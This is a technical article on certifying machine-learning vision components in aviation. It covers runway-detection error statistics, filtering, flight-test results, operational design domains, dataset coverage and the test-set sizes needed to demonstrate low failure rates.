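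The allowed failure rates can come from the FAA's limits for small aircraft. The test aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 182, belongs to Class I, where the limit is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour for a major condition and 10⁻⁶ for a catastrophic one. Suppose the aircraft makes one approach per flight hour and the monitor misses one wrong output in 100. On the natural reading of the tree, the condition occurs only if the guidance is wrong and the monitor also fails. The guidance could then be wrong in one approach in 100 in the advisory version and one in 10,000 in the autonomous version. This calculation is valid only if the monitor fails independently of the network, which is doubtful if both rely on the same image.

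### From meters to degrees

The next step is to convert an alert limit in meters into a permitted error in the image. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how strongly the estimated position depends on each of the six quantities, for a runway 30 meters wide. For most aircraft positions, small errors in the image have little effect on the estimate. The main exception is the angle between the runway's sides, which strongly affects the estimated height when the aircraft is high and far away, and the estimated distance and sideways position when it is well off to one side.

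A simple case shows why. For a level camera directly in line with a runway of width w, the height follows from the angle α between the sides:

height = w ÷ (2 · tan(α/2))

Take a 3° approach and a hypothetical alert limit of 10 meters for the height:

| Distance to the runway | True height | Angle between the sides | Angle error that shifts the height by 10 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7 km | 194 m | 8.8° | 0.4° |
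| 1 km | 52 m | 32° | 4.9° |

The same limit in meters is more than ten times as strict for the network at the start of the approach as at 1 km. A maker could tighten the alert limit as the aircraft descends, since a 10-meter height error matters less at a height of 194 meters than at 52 meters. A single angular tolerance for the whole approach would be too loose at one end or needlessly strict at the other.

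### How the errors are distributed

The second network consists of four networks that started training from different random values. Each estimates the six quantities and the standard deviation of its errors, which should be larger for a distant or blurred runway. The system averages the four networks' estimates and increases the standard deviation when their estimates differ. If the predicted standard deviations are correct, the errors divided by them should follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

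On the validation images, these scaled errors had standard deviations between 0.51 and 0.73 and means between −0.11 and 0.28. The errors were thus smaller than the network predicted, which is safer than if they had been larger. But Balduzzi and colleagues had removed one runway from this dataset because its errors were clearly biased and would have shifted the estimated glide path up or down.

Results that they report separately for different groups of images, from a point partway through training, are less reassuring:

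| Quantity | Measure | Images withheld from training approaches | Runways never seen in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angle between the sides | Median error | 0.4° | 1.7° |
| | 95th percentile | 1.8° | 6.6° |
| | Within one predicted standard deviation | 78% | 22% |
| Height of the vanishing point | Median error | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels |
| | 95th percentile | 16.8 pixels | 292 pixels |
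| | Within one predicted standard deviation | 73% | 23% |

In a normal distribution, 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation. If the errors were normal and unbiased, a share of 23% would mean that their true spread was more than three times what the network predicted. The network was therefore overconfident on new runways, where users most need its warnings. At 3.7 km, the median angle error of 1.7° on these runways would make the height estimate about 31 meters too low or 46 meters too high.

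The raw errors in the table are also far from normally distributed. If errors are normal and centered on zero, their 95th percentile is 2.9 times the median. For the vanishing point, the ratio was about 10 on familiar runways and 17 on new ones. Part of the excess arises because the data mix near and distant runways. Scaling the errors by their predicted standard deviations should remove that effect, and the scaled errors do look roughly normal, departing mostly at the extremes.

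Safety depends on those extremes. Under a normal distribution, one error in 10,000 exceeds 3.9 standard deviations, and one in a million exceeds 4.9. With roughly 12,000 validation images, we would expect about one error beyond 3.9 standard deviations and none beyond 4.9. The data can therefore support a normal model for ordinary errors but can hardly test it at the extremes.

### What the statistical guarantee covers

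Balduzzi and colleagues then calculate how far the average scaled error on all possible images could be from the average they measured. For normal errors, the difference is at most

√2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) ÷ √n

Here n is the number of independent test images, σ is an upper limit for the standard deviation, δ is the probability of having drawn a misleading dataset, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. With σ assumed to be below 5, δ set to about 10⁻⁸ and n set to one million, the measured averages are accurate to within 0.029. The measured average for the horizontal position of the vanishing point was 0.284, so the true value lies between 0.255 and 0.313. A similar calculation limits the standard deviation.

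The project did not label a separate test set, so the calculation uses the validation results and treats them as if they came from a million test images. With 12,000 images, the margin would be about 0.26 instead of 0.029. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would then need about six weeks to label them.

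Even a real dataset of that size would guarantee only the mean and the standard deviation. Engineers have to assume a distribution to estimate the frequency of dangerous errors from these. With a normal distribution, an alert limit 3.9 standard deviations from the mean meets an objective of 10⁻⁴. Without any assumption about the shape, Chebyshev's inequality requires 100 standard deviations, which no usable landing system could achieve. The argument therefore relies on the normal distribution holding in the tail.

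### What a filter can remove

Position estimates from single images are noisy, so the system smooths them with a Kalman filter. For each image, the filter predicts the new position from the previous one and a model of how aircraft move. It then corrects the prediction toward the network's estimate by an amount that depends on how uncertain each is. This filter assumes that the network's errors are normally distributed, average to zero, and are independent from one image to the next.

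If the errors are independent, some position estimates are too high and others too low, so averaging partly cancels the errors. The average over N images then has a typical error √N times smaller than that of a single estimate. Averaging helps less when neighboring images have similar errors, and it does not reduce a constant bias.

To measure how long errors persist, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation time, which is roughly how far apart two images must be before their errors count as unrelated. If ρ(t) is the correlation between errors t images apart, the correlation time in images is 1 + 2 · Σ ρ(t). Averaged over the training approaches, it was about 3 seconds, or 18 images. In one validation approach, at Buochs in Switzerland, it ranged from 0.6 seconds for the angle between the sides to 6 seconds for the runway's inclination. Correlated errors also weaken the guarantee above,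 since a million video frames with a correlation time of 18 images carry about as much information as 55,000 independent ones.

The following table shows how much of a single image's typical error remains after plain averaging. The column for correlated errors assumes the correlation decays exponentially with a correlation time of 3 seconds.

| Averaging period | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Constant bias |
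| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds (12 images) | 29% | 82% | 100% |
| 10 seconds (60 images) | 13% | 51% | 100% |
| 30 seconds (180 images) | 7% | 31% | 100% |

A Kalman filter does better than plain averaging because it accounts for the aircraft's movement, but it has the same problem. Correlated errors also make it understate its uncertainty. In the 10-second row, software that treated the errors as independent would report an uncertainty of 13% when the real one was 51%, so a protection level based on the 13% figure would be about four times too small.

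Balduzzi and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated approaches, one straight and one curved. They ran each 20 times, adding random errors with the distribution they had estimated for the network. Without a filter, the estimates of height and sideways position were fairly good on the straight approach but very noisy on the curved one. A moving average over 2 seconds reduced the noise but left some outliers on the curved approach. The Kalman filter reduced the noise much further and left no large outliers. This shows that the filter works under its assumptions, but the simulated errors were independent between images, whereas the team had measured correlated errors. The simulated errors also had little bias, because the problematic runway was missing from the data. The team acknowledges that a full analysis would have to account for the correlation.

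The correlation time also doesn't reflect a bias that lasts for a whole approach, because the calculation first subtracts the average error of the series. Makers therefore need to examine the average error of each approach separately and compare it across runways. Such biases can have ordinary causes, such as an incorrect runway width in the database. If the listed width is 10% too small, every estimate of height and distance is 10% too small, and the filter passes the error on unchanged. Successive estimates still agree with each other, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

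### Missed runways and lost locks

The guidance also fails if the first network doesn't find the runway. The tracking software accepts a runway after a set number of consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. If the network misses the runway in 5% of images and the software requires five consecutive detections, it accepts a runway after 5.8 images on average, or about one second.

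A longer wait before dropping a runway makes interruptions much rarer. At a miss rate of 10% and six images per second, independent misses give these results:

| Misses in a row before the lock is lost | Average time between lost locks |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 5 hours |
| 7 | 3 weeks |
| 9 | 6 years |

Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that the probability of an interruption during a five-minute track is 1.6% with a limit of five misses and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ with a limit of ten. But a higher limit means the system extrapolates the runway's position for longer, and their fault tree lists an extrapolated position as a cause of wrong guidance.

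The probability of never detecting a runway also falls quickly with time. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance of going 50 images (8.3 seconds) without five detections in a row is about one in a million. These numbers have the same weakness as the binomial calculation for taxiway signs, because they assume that misses are independent. Balduzzi and colleagues assume this for simplicity and note that a complete assessment would include correlations between misses.

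### The flight tests

On March 31, 2021, a Cessna with a camera under its right wing made two flights in Florida with FAA staff on board. The pilot flew eighteen approaches to four runways at two airports, by the report's count, which apparently excludes the landing at the end of each flight. For training, the developers had used 25 approaches to one of these runways, two to another, and none to the two parallel runways at Vero Beach.

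On the first flight, the system performed well on the familiar runway but lost it for a few seconds when the pilot deliberately turned sharply. The onboard computer could run the detection network only every 1.4 seconds. At Vero Beach, two of four approaches went well. In the other two, the parallel runway came into view first and the system did not lock on to the right one. It also briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like a runway.

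On the second flight, in the evening, the system performed well on three approaches to the other Vero Beach runway despite strong glare, although it underestimated height and distance because the database had the wrong runway width. The glide angle stayed within 0.3° of the GPS value, as expected, since an error in scale does not affect angles. As the light faded, the system detected the next runway later and later, but always from more than 1 nautical mile away. It did not engage for the final landing, when the light was well below its specified limits. The FAA pilots pointed out that they could still see the runway in evening conditions in which the system did not detect it.

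The total number of failures is unclear. According to the main text, the system detected that it was in an unhealthy state in the two unsuccessful approaches at Vero Beach and gave no guidance. According to the appendix, which numbers the flights differently, the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance in what seem to be the same two approaches. For a pilot, missing guidance is a minor failure and wrong guidance is a major one. Balduzzi and colleagues report that a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, which they had not yet finished, easily detects this situation. They class the width error as unannounced wrong guidance too, but it counts as a failure only if it exceeded an alert limit that they do not state.

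Even if all eighteen approaches had been independent and free of failures, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 15%, which is about 1,500 times the Class I limit for a major condition. The approaches were not independent samples of normal operation, because they took place on one day in one region and the pilot deliberately made some of them difficult. The flights also cannot confirm small position errors, because the GPS reference had an assumed uncertainty of 10 meters.

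The flight tests were still useful because they revealed causes of failure that the calculations had left out. If misses are independent, a 10% miss rate gives a one-in-a-million chance of missing a runway for eight seconds. But in two of four approaches, a parallel runway prevented the system from locking onto the correct one. Flight tests on this scale can be used to correct a fault tree, but not to estimate its probabilities.

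### Catching wrong estimates in flight

Later researchers have worked on detecting such errors as they happen. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network that marks points on the runway, such as its corners, and predicts how uncertain each point's position is. Software then rejects the points if they are inconsistent with one another, a method borrowed from satellite navigation receivers.

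Bruvik and colleagues explain how the check works. Four corners have eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare coordinates for the check. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, divides each remaining discrepancy by its predicted standard deviation, and adds up the squares of the results. If nothing is wrong, the probability that this sum exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 13.8 rejects one good image in 1,000. If another instrument supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain, and the check is stronger because it has five spare coordinates.

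The check cannot find errors that are consistent with a different position. If the network places all four corners exactly where they would appear from 20 meters higher, they fit together perfectly. Bruvik and colleagues point out that without assumptions about possible faults, the protection level would be infinite. They therefore use a list of possible faults, each with its own probability, and define the protection level as the smallest error ℓ for which

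Σ P(fault) · P(error > ℓ and no rejection | fault) ≤ permitted risk − risk of faults not on the list

This gives the maker a bound to compare with the alert limit, but it requires a probability for each fault. Satellite operators can estimate these probabilities from records of failures. For a network, someone would have to find out how often it misplaces one corner or, worse, several at once in a consistent way, as it might on an unfamiliar runway.

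The method also needs trustworthy predictions of ordinary errors. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes how to add them to an existing type of network after training and pass them to a Kalman filter. Modeling the errors with a normal distribution suited the landing images well, because runways vary little in appearance during an approach and other objects seldom hide their corners. Whether such results carry over to other runways is less clear. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which provides runway datasets and a benchmark, studies of camera-based landing typically use proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe the intended operating conditions in detail.

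### Letting simulated flights set the limit

An alert limit on the size of an error is the same for errors in either direction. Near the ground, an estimate that is 10 meters too high can make an autopilot descend too far, while one that is 10 meters too low only keeps the aircraft above its intended path. The Daedalean simulation could not show this difference because the simulated aircraft followed a fixed path regardless of the system's estimates. In a closed-loop simulation, the controller acts on the estimates, so an error affects where the aircraft goes next.

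Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, use this approach to calculate how dangerous each error is in each situation. They replace the camera and network with a statistical model of the errors, so this step doesn't require generating images. For each combination of situation and error, they calculate the range of outcomes if the controller acts on that error and later errors follow the model. They can then average over all outcomes or only the worst ones, which is more cautious when the finished network's errors are not yet known.

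The introductory example is a controller that balances a pendulum. When the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side and the network estimates 0.4, the controller pushes it back. When the network estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, but the second is much more dangerous. A network trained to avoid the dangerous errors kept the pendulum up for an average of 492 out of 500 time steps, compared with 234 for a network with ordinary training.

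They then applied the method to a network that detects other aircraft, using 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near collision if the aircraft took no action. A missed detection mattered most when there was just enough time left to avoid the other aircraft, and little once a collision had become inevitable. Training on more images from the critical situations reduced near collisions by 33%. Penalizing dangerous errors during training as well brought the reduction to 37%.

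Corso and colleagues used the calculated risk to train networks, but engineers could also use it to set tolerances. At each point on an approach, they would permit only errors whose added risk fits within the safety objective. The tolerance would then depend on the aircraft's position and the direction of the error, and the simulation would account for how long errors last.

The result depends on how realistic the simulation is. The encounters involved aircraft flying in straight lines, and Corso and colleagues assumed that false detections do not affect the risk of a collision. That leaves out other accidents, such as hitting the ground after a needless avoidance maneuver. They do not claim that their method guarantees safety, and it does not yet cover systems that filter their estimates over time. To apply it to the landing system, engineers would have to simulate the filter's memory, as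 well as biases that last for a whole approach.

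## Defining the conditions a dataset must cover

Before collecting data, engineers must specify which conditions the component will face and how common each one is. This specification, called the operational design domain, determines which images they need. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies defining this domain as a key remaining challenge. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for it but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the aircraft's operation into a description of the network's inputs.

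### Listing the parameters

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla et al., 2023) describes an approach from the industry committees writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. Engineers start with the conditions in which the whole aircraft must operate, assign part of them to each subsystem, and narrow that part again for the trained model. At each level they list parameters, give each a permitted range and, where it matters, state how often its values occur. The parameters fall into three groups: the environment outside the aircraft, the aircraft's operation (such as altitude, speed and pitch), and the health of the system, for instance whether the component must keep working with a degraded sensor.

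For the landing system in the previous section, Balduzzi and colleagues list parameters like these:

| Kind | Parameters | Examples of requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position and attitude | Distance, height, approach angle, sideways deviation, heading, pitch, roll | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles away; 100 to 2,300 feet up; angle of 2.5° to 8° |
| Light and weather | Height and direction of the sun, season, clouds, precipitation, runway lights | Daylight and clear weather |
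| Location | Runway width, length and type; surrounding terrain; parallel runways | Runway completely visible |
| Image | Brightness, contrast, sharpness | Brightness 30 to 140; contrast 25 to 95; sharpness above 4.5 |

None of these parameters describes the state of the camera. A maker would also have to specify whether the network must work with a dirty lens or a camera that has shifted in its mount.

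The conditions include image measures because the weather and the sun's position do not fully determine what a camera records. Cima and colleagues define brightness as the average intensity of the pixels and contrast as the standard deviation of their gray values. They also suggest entropy, which is higher when an image has a lot of texture. An image that is half glare and half shadow can have a normal average brightness, so it helps to calculate the measures for parts of the image too. Software can brighten a dark image until it falls within the permitted range, but this does not restore detail the camera failed to capture. Cima and colleagues point out that the brightened image then differs from normal ones in some other parameter, possibly one that nobody is tracking.

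Engineers also have to work out how the aircraft's position affects the image. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, do this for LARD, a public dataset for runway detection. They define an approach cone by the distance to the runway, the vertical and sideways angles of the approach, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. They then use standard camera geometry to calculate where in the image the runway can appear and how large. Because they limit pitch to between −8° and 0°, for example, the runway never appears at the very top or bottom.

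### Checking and narrowing the ranges

Setting a separate range for each parameter defines a box, and the real domain is often only part of it. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a takeoff component that covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. These ranges include an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, which is impossible because no runway is that high.

The published landing requirements have similar problems at the extremes of their ranges. An aircraft 2,300 feet above the runway and 2 nautical miles away is at an angle of almost 11° to it, well outside the range of 2.5° to 8° if that range refers to the angle of approach. In the LARD cone, the distance runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, measured to an aiming point 300 meters beyond the start of the runway. Taken literally, the lower limit puts the aircraft 150 meters past the start, although Cappi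 and colleagues also require the whole runway to be visible. Developers can find such conflicts with simple arithmetic before paying for data.

Engineers can also narrow the domain when they lack data. In the takeoff example, there are too few recorded takeoffs below sea level, so Kaakai and colleagues restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. Other parts of the component then have to recognize and handle takeoffs below sea level. Engineers may instead need to widen the domain if it omits relevant conditions. Heavy cargo aircraft may exceed the example's limit of Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the maker must either exclude them or extend the speed range.

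Cappi and colleagues narrowed their domain several times. They required standard stripes at the start of the runway and excluded positions from which the aircraft could be approaching two runways at once. They then limited the domain to clear daylight because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, though they later added a flight simulator that can. Each restriction makes the dataset easier to build but the system less useful, and the operating rules have to enforce the restriction. For instance, excluding closely spaced parallel runways would have removed from the domain the situation in which the landing system failed at Vero Beach, but pilots would still encounter such runways.

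### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it contains every relevant condition in the domain. It is representative if those conditions also occur in the same proportions as in operation. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls for data that are complete, representative, relevant and accurate, but does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

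The two properties favor different ways of collecting data. LARD's synthetic training images cover positions throughout the approach cone, which helps completeness. The real flights in the landing project mostly followed the usual glide path and stayed near the runway's centerline, as normal traffic does. They provided few images from positions both unusually high and far to one side, partly because such approaches are dangerous to fly.

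To check whether LARD was representative, Cappi and colleagues assumed that the test images reflected the domain and compared the training images with them. The runways had similar positions and sizes in both sets. This comparison can show that the training and test images are alike, but both sets could still differ from real operation in the same way. Checking for that requires information from outside the dataset, such as weather records and real flight tracks. The proportions of different conditions may also vary from place to place. Cappi and colleagues note that Toulouse and Montreal have different weather, so a single worldwide distribution could be wrong for both.

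Their definition of representativeness requires the distribution of each parameter to match its specification, but this is too weak if parameters are related. Suppose the sun is low in 10% of approaches and the runway is wet in 10%. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 1% of approaches, but in a place with low winter sun and frequent rain they might coincide in 5%. A network that misses half of all runways when both conditions occur, because of glare off the wet surface, would miss 0.5% of runways for this reason in the first case and 2.5% in the second. A dataset could therefore have the right share of low sun and of wet runways and still understate this failure rate by a factor of five. Engineers need to know how often conditions occur together, at least for combinations that could plausibly cause errors.

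### Counting cells

Engineers can measure completeness by dividing each parameter into levels and treating every combination of levels as a cell. The coverage ratio is the share of cells that contain at least one image. This ratio depends on how finely they divide the parameters. With a single cell, any dataset has full coverage. In the landing project, about 70% of 1,000 position cells contained data.

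The placement of the distance boundaries also matters. Five equal intervals between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles would each be 0.34 miles long. As an aircraft approaches, the runway roughly doubles in apparent size across the nearest interval but grows by only a fifth across the farthest. Setting the boundaries so that the runway grows by the same factor in every interval, about 1.46, would group images that are more similar as inputs to the network.

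The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Six parameters with five levels each make 5⁶, or 15,625, cells, and a seventh would raise this to 78,125. Ordinary flights will not fill them all. If the rarest level of each of the six parameters occurs 5% of the time and the parameters are independent, the cell that combines all the rarest levels accounts for one image in 64 million.

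Whether this cell matters depends on the safety objective. Even if the network always failed there, the cell would add only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to the failure rate. That is negligible against the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for taxiway signs, but it is sixteen times the limit for a catastrophic condition in an airliner. One empty cell for light rain could invalidate the whole test, even though three hundred empty cells may be harmless if aircraft almost never enter them. The total share of operation that falls in empty cells is therefore more informative than their number, because it limits how much they can add to the failure rate.

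Testers of conventional software often reduce the work by covering only pairs of levels. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 375 combinations to cover. Each image covers 15 of them, and 25 well-chosen conditions can cover all 375. In one such set, the levels are numbered from 0 to 4, and the first two parameters, a and b, take all 25 combinations. The other four parameters are the remainders of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5.

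| What the 25 conditions cover | Covered | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of levels | 375 | 375 |
| Combinations of three levels | 500 | 2,500 |
| Complete cells | 25 | 15,625 |

Pairwise coverage is useful for finding gaps with few tests, but it leaves out 80% of the three-way combinations. A failure that requires low sun, a wet surface and a runway facing the sun would probably go untested. Covering a pair also takes only one image. If the network misses 10% of runways under some combination of conditions, a single image has a 90% chance of not revealing the problem. Since the 25 conditions don't reflect how often each occurs in operation, the share of errors among them is not a failure rate.

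### Reweighting an enriched test set

Engineers often add extra images of rare conditions to a test set, because a random sample contains too few to examine. The raw error rate on such a set is too high if those conditions are difficult. To correct it, they measure the error rate in each condition and weight it by that condition's share of operation:

failure rate = Σ (share of operation) × (error rate in that condition)

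This is Pai's formula for the failure probability, applied to groups of images instead of individual ones. Take the sign detector from the first section, which misses 40% of signs in low sun and 1% otherwise, at an airport where 2% of images have low sun. A test set with 500 images of each kind would produce 200 misses in low sun and 5 in other light:

| Condition | Images | Misses | Share of operation | Contribution to failure rate |
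| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low sun | 500 | 200 | 2% | 0.8% |
| Other light | 500 | 5 | 98% | 0.98% |
| Total | 1,000 | 205 | 100% | 1.8% |

The raw miss rate is 20.5%, more than eleven times the true 1.8%.

Five misses account for more than half of the corrected figure. One more miss in ordinary light would raise it by 0.2 percentage points, while one more in low sun would hardly change it. If the images are independent, the corrected rate has a typical sampling error of 0.44 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.42 for a random sample of the same size. The enriched set gives a much better estimate of the low-sun miss rate, with a typical error of 2 percentage points instead of 11. If the overall rate were the only goal, the best share of low-sun images would be about 9%. A maker who wants to examine rare conditions closely therefore still needs plenty of ordinary images.

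The correction also works only if the shares are right, and it cannot account for a condition that is missing from the test set. The weights must be based on the event that the safety objective limits. If the objective is set per sign, the weights should be shares of sign encounters rather than of images, because an aircraft records many more images of a sign when it taxis slowly.

### Conditions that are not on the list

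All of these checks use the listed parameters. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for inputs that look normal on those parameters but that engineers would have excluded if they had listed another one. In the takeoff example, the list contains altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. An aircraft at a given speed has a lower Mach number in warm air, so on a warm day a network trained only on cool-weather takeoffs could receive a familiar Mach number that corresponds to a higher speed than in training.

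Such inputs may be impossible to detect in flight because, as Kaakai and colleagues argue, engineers who knew which feature to monitor would have put it on the list. A range check can catch the effect if the network's output is implausible enough, but otherwise the main protection is a thorough search for parameters during development.

Test results can help with this search. If the network misses 2% of runways at one airport and 12% at another, and the images belong to the same cell and are numerous enough to rule out chance, the airports must differ in some way that isn't on the list. Engineers can also examine which parts of an image the network relies on. Cappi and colleagues suggest sorting these parts by their relevance to the task. A runway detector should use the runway's outline and markings. It may use tire marks, but it has to work without them, since not every runway has many.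 If it relies on the color of the surrounding vegetation, season or region has probably become a hidden factor.

Another approach doesn't require anyone to name the factor. Engineers compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers, for example with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses images and the other tries to reconstruct them. They can then compare the compressed dataset with compressed images from real operation. These images need no labels, so using very many of them takes relatively little work. If one group of operational images lies far from everything in the dataset, engineers can look at the group to find out what its images have in common.

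A dataset can pass this comparison and still have the wrong distribution. Autoencoders learn to reproduce whole images and may discard small details, such as the single pixel that contains a distant helicopter. Cima and colleagues add that engineers can measure how well the images survive compression but struggle to determine which compressed values are possible and how often each should occur. The operational sample may also be too small. For taxiway signs, the safety objective allowed about one completely missed sign in 6,700 encounters. A condition that occurs that rarely would be absent from 86% of samples of 1,000 encounters, and the comparison could not then reveal that the dataset lacked it too.

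### Errors in the labels

Tests compare the network's output with labels, so wrong labels limit how low an error rate they can measure. Suppose 0.5% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong, and that the network's errors are unrelated to them. A perfect network would then seem to be wrong in 0.5% of images:

| True error rate | Measured error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
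| 0 | 0.5% |

Label errors of this size hardly matter for a permitted miss rate of 10% per image, but they make it impossible to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand. Engineers can confirm lower error rates by checking every case where the network and the label disagree, and correcting any wrong labels.

This review leaves out cases where the network and the labels are wrong in the same way. If annotators consistently overlook small, distant aircraft, a network that learns from their labels will tend to overlook them too. The test then counts the network's misses as correct answers, so the measured error rate is too low. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the usual performance measures cannot expose such systematic errors, and they recommend comparing labels with independent sources such as satellite navigation tracks.

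Their project also separated the people who produced labels from those who accepted them. Developers specified what they needed, and a separate team labeled the images and returned them as a batch. An inspector then examined a small random sample and could accept or reject the batch but not correct individual labels, which prevented the inspector from fixing the few visible errors and passing the rest. But small samples can only catch high error rates. If 1% of the labels are wrong, an inspector who checks 50 finds no error about 60% of the time.

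Software can label synthetic images automatically using the runway's coordinates. Cappi and colleagues consider this enough to meet their accuracy requirement for labels. Automatic labeling eliminates careless clicks by human labelers, but if the airport database has a wrong coordinate for one corner of a runway, every label for that runway will be wrong in the same direction.

### Separating training and test data

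If developers divide nearly identical video frames randomly between training and test data, the network can do well on the test by remembering scenes it has already seen. Balduzzi and colleagues avoided relying on a random division alone by using several validation sets. These are the errors in the estimated position of the runway's threshold, the line where the landing surface begins, at one point during training:

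| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random images from training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 |
| Other approaches at Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 |
| Other approaches in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| Other approaches at Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 |
| Runways never seen in training | 17.3 | 312.5 |

At Buochs and in Florida, withholding complete approaches gave about the same median error as withholding random images. Only withholding entire runways fully revealed the weakness on new runways described in the previous section. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorized some aspects of its training runways.

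How to split the data between training and testing depends on the system's intended use. If the system is approved only for a list of airports that are all in the training data, it makes sense to test it on new flights to those airports, preferably on different days and with different cameras. If pilots may use it at any airport in the domain, the test must use airports that have no images, real or synthetic, in the training data.

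Separating data by airport makes representative testing harder, because the number of airports in the test matters more than the number of images. The landing project collected more than 200,000 labeled real images, but from only 14 airports. If a maker reserved four of these airports for testing, even a million images of them would show little about how much performance varies among the world's airports. Cappi and colleagues describe a related tradeoff in choosing the number of images per runway for LARD. Thousands are likely to be very similar, while a few dozen may miss unusual positions.

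### Synthetic images

Synthetic images can fill cells that are dangerous or expensive to fly, and developers can control their conditions exactly. They either alter real images, for example by rotating them or changing their contrast, or render new scenes. The landing project added about 30,000 rendered images to its real ones, and alterations brought the training set to around 100 million samples.

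These alterations can have side effects. Pilots usually approach with the wings level, but the developers rotated the training images randomly so that the network would learn to handle roll. On real approaches with level wings, Balduzzi and colleagues found a slight systematic error in the predicted vertical position of the threshold, which they attribute to this difference between the training data and real operation. They did not alter validation images and kept rendered images in a separate validation set.

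The median error for the threshold was 0.8 pixels on randomly withheld rendered images, which was half the error on comparable real images, compared with 17.3 pixels on new runways. Balduzzi and colleagues say that results on rendered images do not indicate how the system will perform in the real world. Cappi and colleagues leave it to future work to show that their synthetic images represent real ones, although the two look very similar to a person. A network may respond to differences in texture or sensor noise that people don't notice.

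One way to test how closely rendered images resemble real ones is to render real approaches, with the same position and light, and compare the network's errors image by image. Similar average errors would not be enough, because the network might fail on different images in each set. Close agreement would support using rendered images under the conditions tested. If the real approaches all took place in clear weather, it would be much weaker evidence for using them in fog or snow, the conditions for which makers most want synthetic data.

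For this reason, failures on synthetic images are more useful to a safety assessment than successes. If the network fails in rendered glare, engineers know what to look for on the next test flight, whereas a success may only mean that the renderer made the glare too easy. Makers should also report coverage separately for real and synthetic images, since synthetic images can fill every cell and bring the coverage ratio to 100% without adding any evidence from real flights.

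### What the MLEAP project found

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA commissioned partly to find out how makers can demonstrate that their data are complete and representative. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviews more than 80 sources on methods and tools. The researchers tried the most promising methods on small datasets first, then larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks: finding damage on aircraft in photographs, avoiding collisions between drones, and transcribing air traffic control speech.

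The methods gave some useful information about images and tables of numbers, and the researchers rejected few of the methods. However, they obtained no helpful results with compressed representations of speech. Most of the tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness directly, and none could isolate even some of the factors. A maker therefore cannot tell from a poor score whether the dataset lacks a weather condition, has the wrong proportions or contains bad labels. The MLEAP Consortium calls the information from these methods "fuzzy" and concludes that experts must interpret it and that no single method is enough.

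This makes it unlikely that an authority could soon accept a single score as proof that a dataset is adequate. The researchers instead recommend that engineers use the operational design domain to decide what data to collect before training, then use the trained model's errors to find where the dataset is weak and add data there. If those errors come from the test set, engineers need a new test set to measure the failure rate.

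## How many samples a failure rate requires

The size of the test set depends mainly on how low a failure rate the maker has to show. No test can prove that a network meets that rate, because one that fails too often may still pass by luck. Testers can only make the test set large enough that this is improbable.

### Tests without a failure

If a network fails in a share p of independent trials, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly want a network exactly at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

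(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A maker who sees no failure in 3 ÷ p trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. The same rule applies to hours if the failure rate per hour is constant, because the probability of no failure in T hours is then e^(−pT).

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours required | One system running nonstop | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
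| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

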